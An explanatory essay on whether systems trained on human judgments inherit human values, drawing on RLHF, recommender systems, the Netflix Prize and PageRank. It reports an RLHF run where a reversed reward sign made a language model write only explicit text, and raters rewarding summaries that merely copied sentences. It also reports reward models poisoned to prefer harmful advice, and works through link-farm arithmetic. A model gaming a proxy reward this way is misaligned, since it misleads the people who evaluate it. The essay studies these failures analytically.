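# Do systems built from human judgments inherit human values?

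## What it would mean for a system to inherit human values

Many computer systems get much of their ability from recorded human judgments. Search engines rank web pages partly by the links people have made to them. Recommender systems, which choose films or videos to show people, learn from ratings and clicks. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgments of earlier answers. Each recorded link, rating, click, demonstration, text or comparison is a signal, and the people who produced the signals are the system's contributors. A long-running question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in keeping with human values, is whether systems inherit their contributors' values along with the ability.

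A traditional chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, then picks the sequence that leads to the best position it can find. Its programmers supply the rules and a formula for scoring positions, but it otherwise depends little on human judgment. PageRank, the method behind Google's first search engine, depends on human judgment almost entirely, because it ranks pages by the links between them and treats each link roughly as a vote for the page it points to.

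Neither the link counter nor the chess engine wants anything in the ordinary sense, but we can ask what each program's output favours. The link counter relies on human judgments, but its output doesn't necessarily favour what people want. People link to pages they admire, pages they are mocking and pages whose owners paid them, and a simple count treats all these links alike. The chess engine uses no record of human games, yet it plays for exactly the result its user wants. So we can know where a system's ability comes from without knowing what its output favours.

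### Three meanings of "inherit"

A system might inherit human values by representing them, meaning that something inside it tracks what people value well enough to predict which of two outcomes they would prefer. It might inherit them in its typical behaviour, by doing what an ordinary contributor would do in the same situation. Or it might act in ways the contributors would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think.

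In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple example of reflective endorsement. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his choice but wouldn't get him the diamond. A system that copied Fred faithfully would also pick box A. Yudkowsky extends the idea from missing facts to character. People have desires they would rather be without, and he separates the "human", meaning what people are, from the "humane", meaning what they wish they were.

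A system can represent human values without typically acting on them or endorsing them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the clearest case, an accident at OpenAI during an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers paid raters to choose the best of four continuations of a text. They used these choices to build a reward model, which scores text by predicting what raters would prefer, and then trained a language model to write text with high scores. During one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error happened to keep the text fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the language model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep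 and found out when training had finished.

The run depended on a good record of the raters' judgments, because without one, training could not have found what they would like least. Yet no rater would have written or approved of those texts. A similar result does not require a typing error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) retrained reward models on 1,000 pairs that marked harmful advice in one field as better. The models came to prefer harmful advice in other fields too, while one model's score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points.

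Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four language models which of ten basic values they would encourage when advising a person in a given dilemma, and then had them write the advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between stated values and advice, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, against about 0.30 for random labels. Having the models reason step by step before answering lowered the score for three of the four. The models were small or ageing by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a questionnaire showing that a model can name human values is little evidence of anything beyond the model's ability to represent them.

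### Four points at which values can be kept or lost

Between the contributors and the finished system lie several choices, and each can let something go.

The earliest choice is whose judgments to sample. Link counting includes only people who make web pages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether a system that learns values from data should learn from everybody's behaviour or leave out people who are manifestly unethical. Either way, somebody makes a moral decision before any learning starts. The choice of raters matters even on simple tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four short texts by tone, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired raters 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

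The signal a system learns from may also not reflect what people value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, and that the click may not reflect their values. Careful comparisons can be incomplete too. In the OpenAI project, raters also judged summaries. They were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but had no instructions to penalize copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. The system copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing online posts and 98% of the time with news articles, and raters preferred its summaries of the posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

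An aggregation rule turns many people's signals into one score, ranking or model. Suppose 60 of 100 contributors prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones. A rule that follows the majority gives short answers every time, while a rule that picks a contributor at random and follows their preference gives short answers 60% of the time. Neither rule is neutral, because the choice between them changes the result even though the signals are the same.

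The last factor is the strength of optimization, meaning how hard the system pushes for a high score. Using star ratings to choose among three nearby restaurants is weak optimization. Training a language model through two million rounds of scored attempts, as the OpenAI team did, is strong optimization, and at that strength small faults in the score begin to matter.

Four terms describe how a system's output can relate to its contributors' judgments. A system *preserves* those judgments when its output matches them, including how far the contributors disagree. It *amplifies* a tendency when that tendency is stronger in the system than among the contributors, for example when they prefer an option 60% of the time and the system chooses it every time. It *distorts* their judgments when the signal or the aggregation rule leads it to favour something the contributors do not. It *drifts* when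 its output matches their judgments less well over time, as people react to it or as training continues.

Under the clause about disagreement in the definition above, a system does not preserve human values if it matches the average person almost perfectly but loses nearly all the variety among people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in ten language models. The researchers gave the models and 47 American adults dilemmas taken from Reddit, with each possible action representing one of ten basic values. On average, the people and the models favoured the values in almost the same proportions, with a correlation of 0.99. But the correlation between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Forty-seven Americans are a small group to represent the millions of people whose writing trained the models, but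 even they varied far more than the models did.

### What voting does to errors

The best case for building systems out of many people's judgments is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

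If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 voters about 99.9% of the time. Among 1,001 such voters, about 551 will typically vote correctly, give or take about 16, so falling below the 501 needed for a majority is rare. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right about 0.1% of the time. A large electorate whose voters are each slightly worse than a coin toss is therefore almost certain to choose wrongly, which Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call the sting in the theorem's tail.

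Independence is the condition that real contributors break most often. They read the same news, speak the same language and are misled by the same tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that such common causes correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Aggregation cancels independent errors but strengthens shared ones. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each voter is right 35% of the time. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, but the majority of 1,001 voters is right in only 80% of cases. In the misleading cases, 65% of individuals err, so the majority errs almost every time, and adding a million voters would not help.

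Goodin and Estlund give the example of the US Senate's Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which passed with 98% of the vote. Nobody is 98% reliable on such questions, and Goodin and Estlund think it far more plausible that the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. Near-unanimity among ratings or links should raise the same suspicion that people relied on a shared false source.

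The theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists before the vote. Questions such as whether a film is enjoyable or a joke is cruel may have no such answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. Without a correct answer, a vote still measures which view is popular, but there are no errors to cancel out.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the quality people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and citations for good research. Every signal described so far is also a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. The law goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

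"Tendency" covers several mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

The *regressional* variant requires only noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an item that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless by itself, since the top-scoring item is still the best choice.

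In the *extremal* variant, optimization leads to cases where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, a reward model fitted to ordinary answers may give the wrong score to an answer unlike any that raters saw.

The *causal* variant arises when the optimizer's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their scores but makes those scores a worse sign of learning. Something similar happens when a website's operators put an item at the top of the page and then treat the extra clicks as proof that people like it.

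Other people cause the *adversarial* variant. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. People who buy links to raise a page's rank do much the same.

Neth argues that how much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on the situation. Suppose happiness x and beauty y matter equally, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The best achievable total of x and y is about 6.6, split evenly. Since beauty is hard to measure, somebody maximizes happiness alone and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That total is worse than the 6 of a society that began with 3 of each, but slightly better than the 4 of one that began with 2 of each. So optimizing a proxy can leave people better off than they were, particularly when they start out badly off or when whatever the proxy omits can't fall below some minimum.

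### Why an exact copy would still fall short

A system that avoided all of this and reproduced its contributors' behaviour exactly would still reproduce their conflicting values, and somebody would have to decide what it should do when contributors disagree. It would also reproduce conduct they regret. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the values people professed on a standard questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with the values behind their choices in the dilemmas. Part of that gap may come from the two ways of measuring, but few people would claim to live entirely by their stated values.

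The usual technical response is to treat human choices as values plus noise. In the most common model, people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, and their mistakes are random, so they average out with enough data. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that human mistakes are often systematic. People react to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Because people share these errors, aggregation strengthens them. We also cannot separate these errors from values by looking at behaviour alone, because the same choices fit someone who pursues one set of goals competently and someone who pursues the opposite goals and always fails. We need an assumption about how people make mistakes to rule out the second interpretation.

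Gabriel concludes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. He does not reject learning from human data, but he does not think it is enough by itself. Reflective endorsement is also risky, because a designer who overrides people's choices in favor of what they would choose if they were wiser can easily replace their values with the designer's own. Yudkowsky himself advises against second-guessing a friend beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. One modest check is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of what the system gave them.

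## 1992 to 2009: predicting taste from other people's ratings

Recommender systems began as a way to deal with too much email. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center were receiving more messages than they could read, and mailing lists and keyword searches did a poor job of picking out the good ones. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described Tapestry, a mail system that let people filter messages by one another's reactions. Goldberg and colleagues called this collaborative filtering. For example, a user with no time for a busy discussion group could ask to see only the messages that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to, knowing that these three read everything and answered the interesting ones.

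Tapestry's users had to know whose reactions to trust, which was feasible inside one laboratory. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied the same idea to Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards where most readers were strangers. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and a server computed whose past ratings were most similar to each reader's own. The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

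### How the neighbour method works

The server first measures how closely two readers' ratings rise and fall together across the articles both have rated. The result is a correlation coefficient, a weight between −1 and 1. To predict a rating, the server starts from the reader's own average and adjusts it by other people's reactions, giving more influence to people with larger weights:

predicted rating = reader's mean + (sum of weight × neighbour's deviation) ÷ (sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs)

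A neighbour's deviation is their rating of the item minus their own mean rating. Suppose a reader's mean is 3. One neighbour, with a weight of 0.8, rated the item 1 point above their own mean, and another, with a weight of 0.4, rated it 0.5 below theirs. The weighted deviations are 0.8 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6. Dividing by the total weight of 1.2 gives 0.5, so the reader's predicted rating is 3.5.

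Because the method works with deviations, differences in how people use the scale matter little. If one reader gives only scores from 3 to 5, another gives only 1 to 3, and they otherwise agree perfectly, a 5 from the first predicts a 3 for the second. Reliable disagreement is useful too, because with a negative weight, one reader's low rating raises another's predicted score. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, Ken tends to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee. Meg has given a new article a high rating and Lee a low one, and both ratings raise Ken's predicted score. Nan has partly agreed with Lee, so the same ratings produce a lower prediction of 3.75 for her.

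An earlier scheme combined everyone's ratings of an article into a single score that both Ken and Nan would have seen. GroupLens predicts a separate score for each person, without relying on a majority or an average reader. It therefore comes close to fully preserving its contributors' judgments, including their disagreements.

GroupLens also gives people a reason to rate honestly. Resnick and colleagues told users to "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article", so a reader who lies makes their own predictions worse. But people get no reward for rating at all, and it is easier to wait for others to do it. In a pilot with four people, the film discussion group was so busy that nobody would read even a quarter of it, and the researchers dropped it from the test.

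At first, little evidence supported the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would agree again. The four pilot users reported that the predictions eventually matched their interests fairly well, but an earlier study of five people reading newswire articles had found almost no correlation between their tastes. People may also agree on one subject and not on another, so GroupLens kept separate ratings for each discussion group. Netflix later provided ratings from the far larger number of people needed for a better test.

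### Matrix factorization and the Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings that roughly 480,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict a hidden set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own system.

The neighbour method struggles with data like these, because two customers who have rated few films in common give the program little to correlate. The most successful single method in the contest was matrix factorization, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain in terms close to those of the neighbour formula. There is again a baseline and an adjustment for personal taste:

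predicted rating = overall mean + film's bias + user's bias + (film's factors · user's factors)

The first three terms add up to the baseline. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the mean rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the mean, and a critical user named Joe tends to give 0.3 less. Joe's baseline for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars.

The last term replaces the neighbours used in GroupLens. The program gives every film a short list of numbers, one for each factor, and every user a list of the same length that records how much they like films high on each factor. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose *Titanic* scores 0.8 on a factor that resembles romance and 0.5 on one that resembles spectacle, while Joe's numbers are −0.5 and 0.4. The last term is then −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, which lowers the prediction to 3.7.

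Nobody specifies what the factors mean. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, predicts a known rating, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over all the ratings. A penalty on large numbers discourages it from memorizing the data. The two most important factors from the Netflix ratings were nonetheless easy to recognize. One had crude comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of both. So a program could represent a good deal about what people look for in films from star ratings alone. Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on the social network X, later used a similar equation, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains.

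The Netflix contest measured error as the square root of the average squared error, which penalizes large misses most. Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an error of about 1.05 stars. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.95, and the winning team reached about 0.86 in 2009 by combining hundreds of models. Measured by squared error, the winners accounted for about a third of the variation that film averages leave unexplained. Some of that third comes from knowing which users rate harshly.

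Some of the remainder is taste that the models missed, but much of it may be noise. In *Big & Personal*, an account of recommendation at Netflix, Amatriain (2013) notes that people's own ratings vary enough to limit how accurate any system can be, and that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold. A household may also share one account, in which case the system learns several people's tastes as if they were one person's.

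Netflix used two methods from the first year's leading entry but never adopted the final winning combination. Amatriain says this was because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering and the company had moved on from predicting ratings. He calls rating error a "proxy question", chosen because it was easier to measure than the quality of recommendations. A viewer who would give a long documentary five stars may still not want to watch it tonight. As a streaming service, Netflix could also see what people played, and it began ranking films by what a member was likely to play and enjoy.

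### The ratings people never give

A system that predicts ratings learns from the ones people chose to enter. If that choice doesn't depend on what the rating would have been, statisticians say the data are missing at random, and the missing ratings do little harm. But people mostly watch films they expect to like, so a film's recorded ratings come largely from people who were inclined to enjoy it.

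Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured the effect using Yahoo!'s internet radio service, where listeners could rate the song that was playing. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, and compared these ratings with ones the same people had entered in ordinary use. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. Where someone had rated the same song both times, the two ratings usually agreed well, so the difference was not due to listeners becoming stricter for the study.

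Marlin and colleagues used a sample of 400 listeners to estimate how likely the service was to have a listener's rating of a song, depending on the score the listener would give it. The chance was 22.5% for a song the listener would give five stars, 6.3% for four, 2.7% for three, 1.1% for two and 1.4% for one. Suppose a listener would give each of the five scores to 200 songs out of 1,000, for a true average of 3. At those rates, the service would have about 68 of their ratings, with an average of 4.4.

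In a survey, 78% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved and 37% for songs that left them neutral. Their dislikes were still missing from the ratings, probably partly because the service used those ratings to decide what to play, so listeners seldom heard songs they hated.

A model that accounted for this pattern predicted ratings of the random songs much better, with an average error of 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that treated missing ratings as random. Making the simpler model more complex improved its fit to the volunteered ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs, so a developer who checked only volunteered ratings would have thought the model was improving. However, Marlin and colleagues got their best result by using random-song ratings from the 400 listeners to estimate what was missing.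 The model did considerably worse when it had to infer part of the pattern on its own.

More recent methods have not removed the difficulty. The 2024 paper *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* compared several on two sets of Yahoo! music ratings, one collected randomly and the other volunteered by users. It reports that all of them made smaller errors on the random set, even though it held far fewer ratings. The comparison is not exact because each set had its own test questions, but having more volunteered ratings clearly did not make up for the effect of people choosing what to rate.

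What collaborative filtering preserves, then, is people's stated taste in the things they chose to try. It says much less about everything else.

### When people can see the score

GroupLens and its successors treat ratings as reports of opinions that people already hold. But when a site displays download counts or average scores, these can influence people's opinions. This influence breaks the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. It is also hard to study in a real market, because nobody can rerun the year a song became a hit to see whether it would be a hit again.

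For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download the songs. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times from the same starting point.

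Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group, which show how much people liked it without outside influence. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than in the independent group, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. Although the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly.

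The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Ranking the songs made success more unequal and less predictable. The second version is more relevant here because nearly every recommender presents its results as a ranked list.

The display amplified small differences and also distorted judgment, since some songs did well in a world largely because of who happened to arrive first. A visitor to any single world could not have known this, and would reasonably have concluded from the clear favourites that people agreed about the music. Salganik and Watts later showed some visitors an inverted popularity ranking. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants, they report that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

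Downloads on a site with 48 unknown songs are quite different from ordinary ratings. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a working news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly altered comments' scores so they could compare reactions to similar comments with different scores. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News in *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

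Resnick and colleagues, who designed GroupLens, had expected the reverse. They thought that undeserved praise would attract readers who then gave lower ratings, while early criticism would persist because nobody would open the article to disagree. Both accounts can be right, because readers can correct a low score only if they still see the item, and a recommender may filter out low-scoring items.

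### Popularity bias and feedback loops

A recommender has popularity bias when it shows widely liked items more often than its users' tastes warrant. Some of this bias comes from discounting averages that are based on few ratings. Suppose a system applies the penalty in matrix factorization once to each film, with a strength of 10. A film with five ratings that average 1 star above the baseline then gets a bias of 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or about 0.33. A film with 5,000 ratings and the same average gets almost 1. Five enthusiastic ratings could easily be luck, so it makes sense to discount them. But the film then appears lower in everybody's list, so fewer people watch it, and it never gets the ratings that would show whether the first five were luck.

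Popularity is also a good predictor of what people will choose. Amatriain describes it as the obvious starting point for maximizing viewing, since the average member is most likely to watch what most others are watching. He also calls it the opposite of personalization, because it gives every member the same list. Netflix's basic ranking formula was a weighted sum of popularity and predicted rating, with the weights learned from past behaviour. If members were choosing from a popularity-weighted list at the time, the weights will partly reflect that list.

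Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They created 100 artificial users with fixed tastes, added ten new items at every step, and had each user pick one item per step. Users chose based on how much they expected to like an item and how high it appeared in their list. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps without recommendations. In the other, it retrained at every step after the first ten, on data that included choices it had influenced.

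Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users had become by dividing the number of items two users had both chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with 50 choices each and 10 in common would score 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap that perfect recommendations would have produced.

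After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes justified, and this excess similarity kept growing without making them better off. Recommending by popularity had the strongest effect across the whole population. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's, as one would expect if the system served unusual tastes badly. Matrix factorization and a method that matched users to item descriptions made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items.

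GroupLens preserves disagreement by making separate predictions for each user, but this does not guarantee that the disagreement will last. The simulation shows drift, because the record of people's choices becomes a worse guide to their tastes even though those tastes do not change.

It is less clear how far this applies to real services. The artificial users already knew, on average, 98% of what an item was worth to them, so a recommender could save them searching but could hardly introduce them to anything they didn't know they would like. People want such discoveries from recommendations to a large extent, and leaving them out makes it harder for any recommender to look useful. But the simulation also didn't count variety as a benefit to users, and Chaney and colleagues expect that the losses would be larger if it had. Recommenders can also lead people to obscure items they would never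 have found alone, and researchers have looked for effects in both directions.

The designers of GroupLens wondered in 1994 whether their system would split Usenet into isolated tribes. They hoped not, because people belong to several groups at once and can carry good ideas between them. Designers can also counter the feedback loop directly. By 2013, Netflix was optimizing parts of its service for diversity as well as accuracy. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting recorded choices to account for the recommender's influence could make users both better off and less alike. Such corrections depend on knowing what the system showed people, so the researchers urge services to log their recommendations alongside what users then chose.

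## 1996 to 2010: hyperlinks counted as votes

GroupLens and Netflix had to ask people for ratings. By the mid-1990s, the web held a much larger record of judgments that people had made without being asked. People who made web pages linked to pages they thought worth visiting, and anyone could see those links. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two graduate students at Stanford, set out to use these links to rank the whole web. They called the method PageRank and built a search engine, Google, around it.

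The web had roughly 150 million pages and 1.7 billion links, according to *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), and matching words was a poor way to search it. A search for "university" on AltaVista, then a leading search engine, returned random-looking pages that contained the word. Sorting pages with "university" in their titles by PageRank put well-known universities first. Another person searched for "wolverine" to find Wolverine Access, a system that University of Michigan students used for administration. Nothing in the site's text showed that it was the wolverine page most people wanted. Its owners could have said so, but many page owners would call their own page the best on the web, so the evidence had to come from other people.

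### How PageRank works

The simplest approach is to count the links that point to a page. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had 62,804 links to its home page in the Stanford database, while most pages had only a few. But a plain count gives a link from the front page of Yahoo, then the best-known web directory, no more weight than a link from a page nobody reads. PageRank weights each link by the score of the page it comes from, and splits that score equally among all the links on the page. In its usual form, the formula for the score of a page p is:

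score of p = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × (sum, over every page that links to p, of that page's score ÷ its number of links)

N is the number of pages, and all the scores add up to 1. The definition is circular, because each page's score depends on the scores of other pages. A program handles this by giving every page the same starting score, then applying the formula to all the pages repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

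The formula also describes a "random surfer" clicking around the web. At each step, the surfer has an 85% chance of following a randomly chosen link on the current page and a 15% chance of jumping to a random page anywhere. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. Without the jump, two pages that linked only to each other would trap the surfer and collect an ever larger share of the score.

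Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The jump gives each page 0.05. A's score is 0.05 plus 0.85 times C's score, since C has only one link. B's score is 0.05 plus 0.85 times half of A's score. C's score is 0.05 plus 0.85 times the sum of half of A's score and all of B's. Each row below applies these rules to the row above it.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
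| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.199 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C has two incoming links and ranks first. A and B have one each, but A scores nearly twice as high as B because it gets C's whole vote, while B gets only half of A's. The method also scales well. The scores settled after about 52 rounds on a database of 322 million links, compared with 45 on a database half that size.

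PageRank is an election with unusual rules. Only people who make pages can vote, and votes from highly ranked pages count for more, so the weight of each vote and the ranking have to be worked out together. In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) asked what someone would have to believe to accept these rules. They used social choice theory, which studies voting systems by listing the conditions a fair one should meet. They found a set of simple conditions that PageRank satisfies, and proved that any ranking method satisfying all of them must give the same ranking as PageRank.

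Their result concerns a simplified version of PageRank without the random jump. One condition is that renaming the pages changes nothing. Another is that a page can pass its vote through a committee of intermediaries, each linking to the pages the original page would have linked to, without affecting the order of the other pages. A third is that merging two pages that link to the same places, but receive links from different pages, leaves the order of all other pages unchanged. These are reasonable conditions for a vote, but none of them concerns why anybody made a link, so the proof supports PageRank's arithmetic only for someone who already accepts that links are votes.

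### Whose view the ranking takes

"The PageRank Citation Ranking" (1998) begins by stating that a page's importance depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. Yet PageRank, unlike GroupLens, gives every reader the same scores. The paper partly addresses this through the random jump, since somebody has to choose where the surfer can land, and that choice can favor pages that suit a particular reader.

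A list called E gives the chance that a jump lands on each page. In most tests, every page was equally likely. The researchers also tried sending every jump to Netscape's home page, where many newcomers to the web started out, and then to the home page of John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research. A page that receives every jump gets at least 15% of the total score, and the pages a few clicks away from it also score well, so each ranking tended to favor the part of the web around the chosen home page.

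In the three-page web, sending every jump to B raises B's score from 0.215 to 0.289 and lowers A's from 0.388 to 0.327, without any change to the links. Choosing E is in effect deciding whose view counts. The uniform version, which may look neutral, gives an equal share to each page rather than to each person, so someone with a thousand pages gets a thousand shares and someone who only reads the web gets none.

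*The PageRank Citation Ranking* also compared the scores with a record of the pages people visited. Pornographic sites had high use but low rank, because people visit them but don't want to link to them publicly. PageRank therefore inherited the values that page makers were willing to display, which can differ from what people look at when they think nobody is watching. Neither links nor visits are obviously the better guide to what people value. Someone who wishes they spent less time on a site might be glad that a search engine relies on links. But links also leave out things that people value and would be embarrassed to mention, such as advice about an illness.

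### A thousand pages with one owner

"The PageRank Citation Ranking" (1998) warns that web pages, unlike academic papers, cost almost nothing to publish, and that a simple program can create huge numbers of them. It adds that any method that counts features people can copy is open to manipulation. But it later describes personalized versions of PageRank, such as the one based on McCarthy's page, as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests".

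These statements can be reconciled because they apply to different choices of E. When E is uniform, the jump gives every page a small score, even if nothing links to it, and the page's owner can pass 85% of that score to any page they like. Someone who wants a high rank for a page can therefore create many other pages that link to it.

Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages that link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Nobody else links to any of these pages. It is convenient to measure scores as multiples of the average page's score, so that the jump gives each page 0.15. Call the target's score x. The 1,000 pages together receive 150 from the jump and 0.85x from the target. The target receives 0.15 from the jump and 85% of everything those pages hold:

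x = 0.15 + 0.85 × (150 + 0.85x) = 127.65 + 0.7225x

Solving this gives x = 127.65 ÷ 0.2775 = 460. The target has 460 times the average page's score with no endorsements from outside the farm. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) gives the general formula, (0.85k + 1) ÷ 1.85 for k supporting pages, and proves that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. If the target linked to nothing instead of back to the supporting pages, it would score only about 128, because the score it received would leave the farm instead of circulating.

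The farm's 1,001 pages have a combined score of 1,001 times the average, the same as 1,001 ordinary pages, but the spammer has moved nearly half of it onto one page. In July 1996 the top page on the web, the download page for Netscape's browser, scored 11,589 times the average. By the formula, a farm of about 25,000 pages would give one page the same score.

Spammers can do better still by cooperating. Two spammers with 1,000 supporting pages each can raise both their targets' scores from 460 to 851 by linking the targets to each other and removing the targets' links back to the supporting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina were not worried about giving spammers ideas, because in their experience spammers already used all of these techniques widely.

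PageRank distorts its contributors' judgments here in a way that GroupLens could not easily have. A fake GroupLens account affects a reader's predictions only if its past ratings correlate with that reader's, whereas a fake web page needs no such record to influence rankings. In terms of Condorcet's jury theorem, the spammer's 1,001 pages are one voter casting 1,001 ballots, so counting more of them doesn't bring the result closer to the truth.

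### TrustRank and the return of the human judge

When every jump lands on McCarthy's home page, the same farm scores exactly zero, because no jump reaches it and no outside page links to it. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) turned this into a practical defence by running PageRank with jumps landing only on a small set of sites that a person had checked. Trust flows outwards along links from these "seed" sites and weakens with every step.

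The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, but spammers can get around this. They post links on unmoderated message boards. They also build "honey pots", pages that combine useful material, such as copies of technical manuals, with hidden links to spam. When respectable sites link to the useful material, they also pass trust to the spam.

To choose seeds, Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites from which one can reach many others by following links. Their first list contained a lot of spam because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. They removed every site that the major human-edited directories didn't list. One of the researchers then examined the top 1,250 remaining sites and accepted 178. An accepted site had to be free of spam and have an identifiable authority behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company. Sites with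 such an authority seemed less likely to deteriorate.

The test used AltaVista's August 2003 index, which covered 31 million sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted the sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sites from each group. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest group, which contained only 665 sites, and half of the usable sample in the ninth and tenth groups. After they re-sorted the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average.

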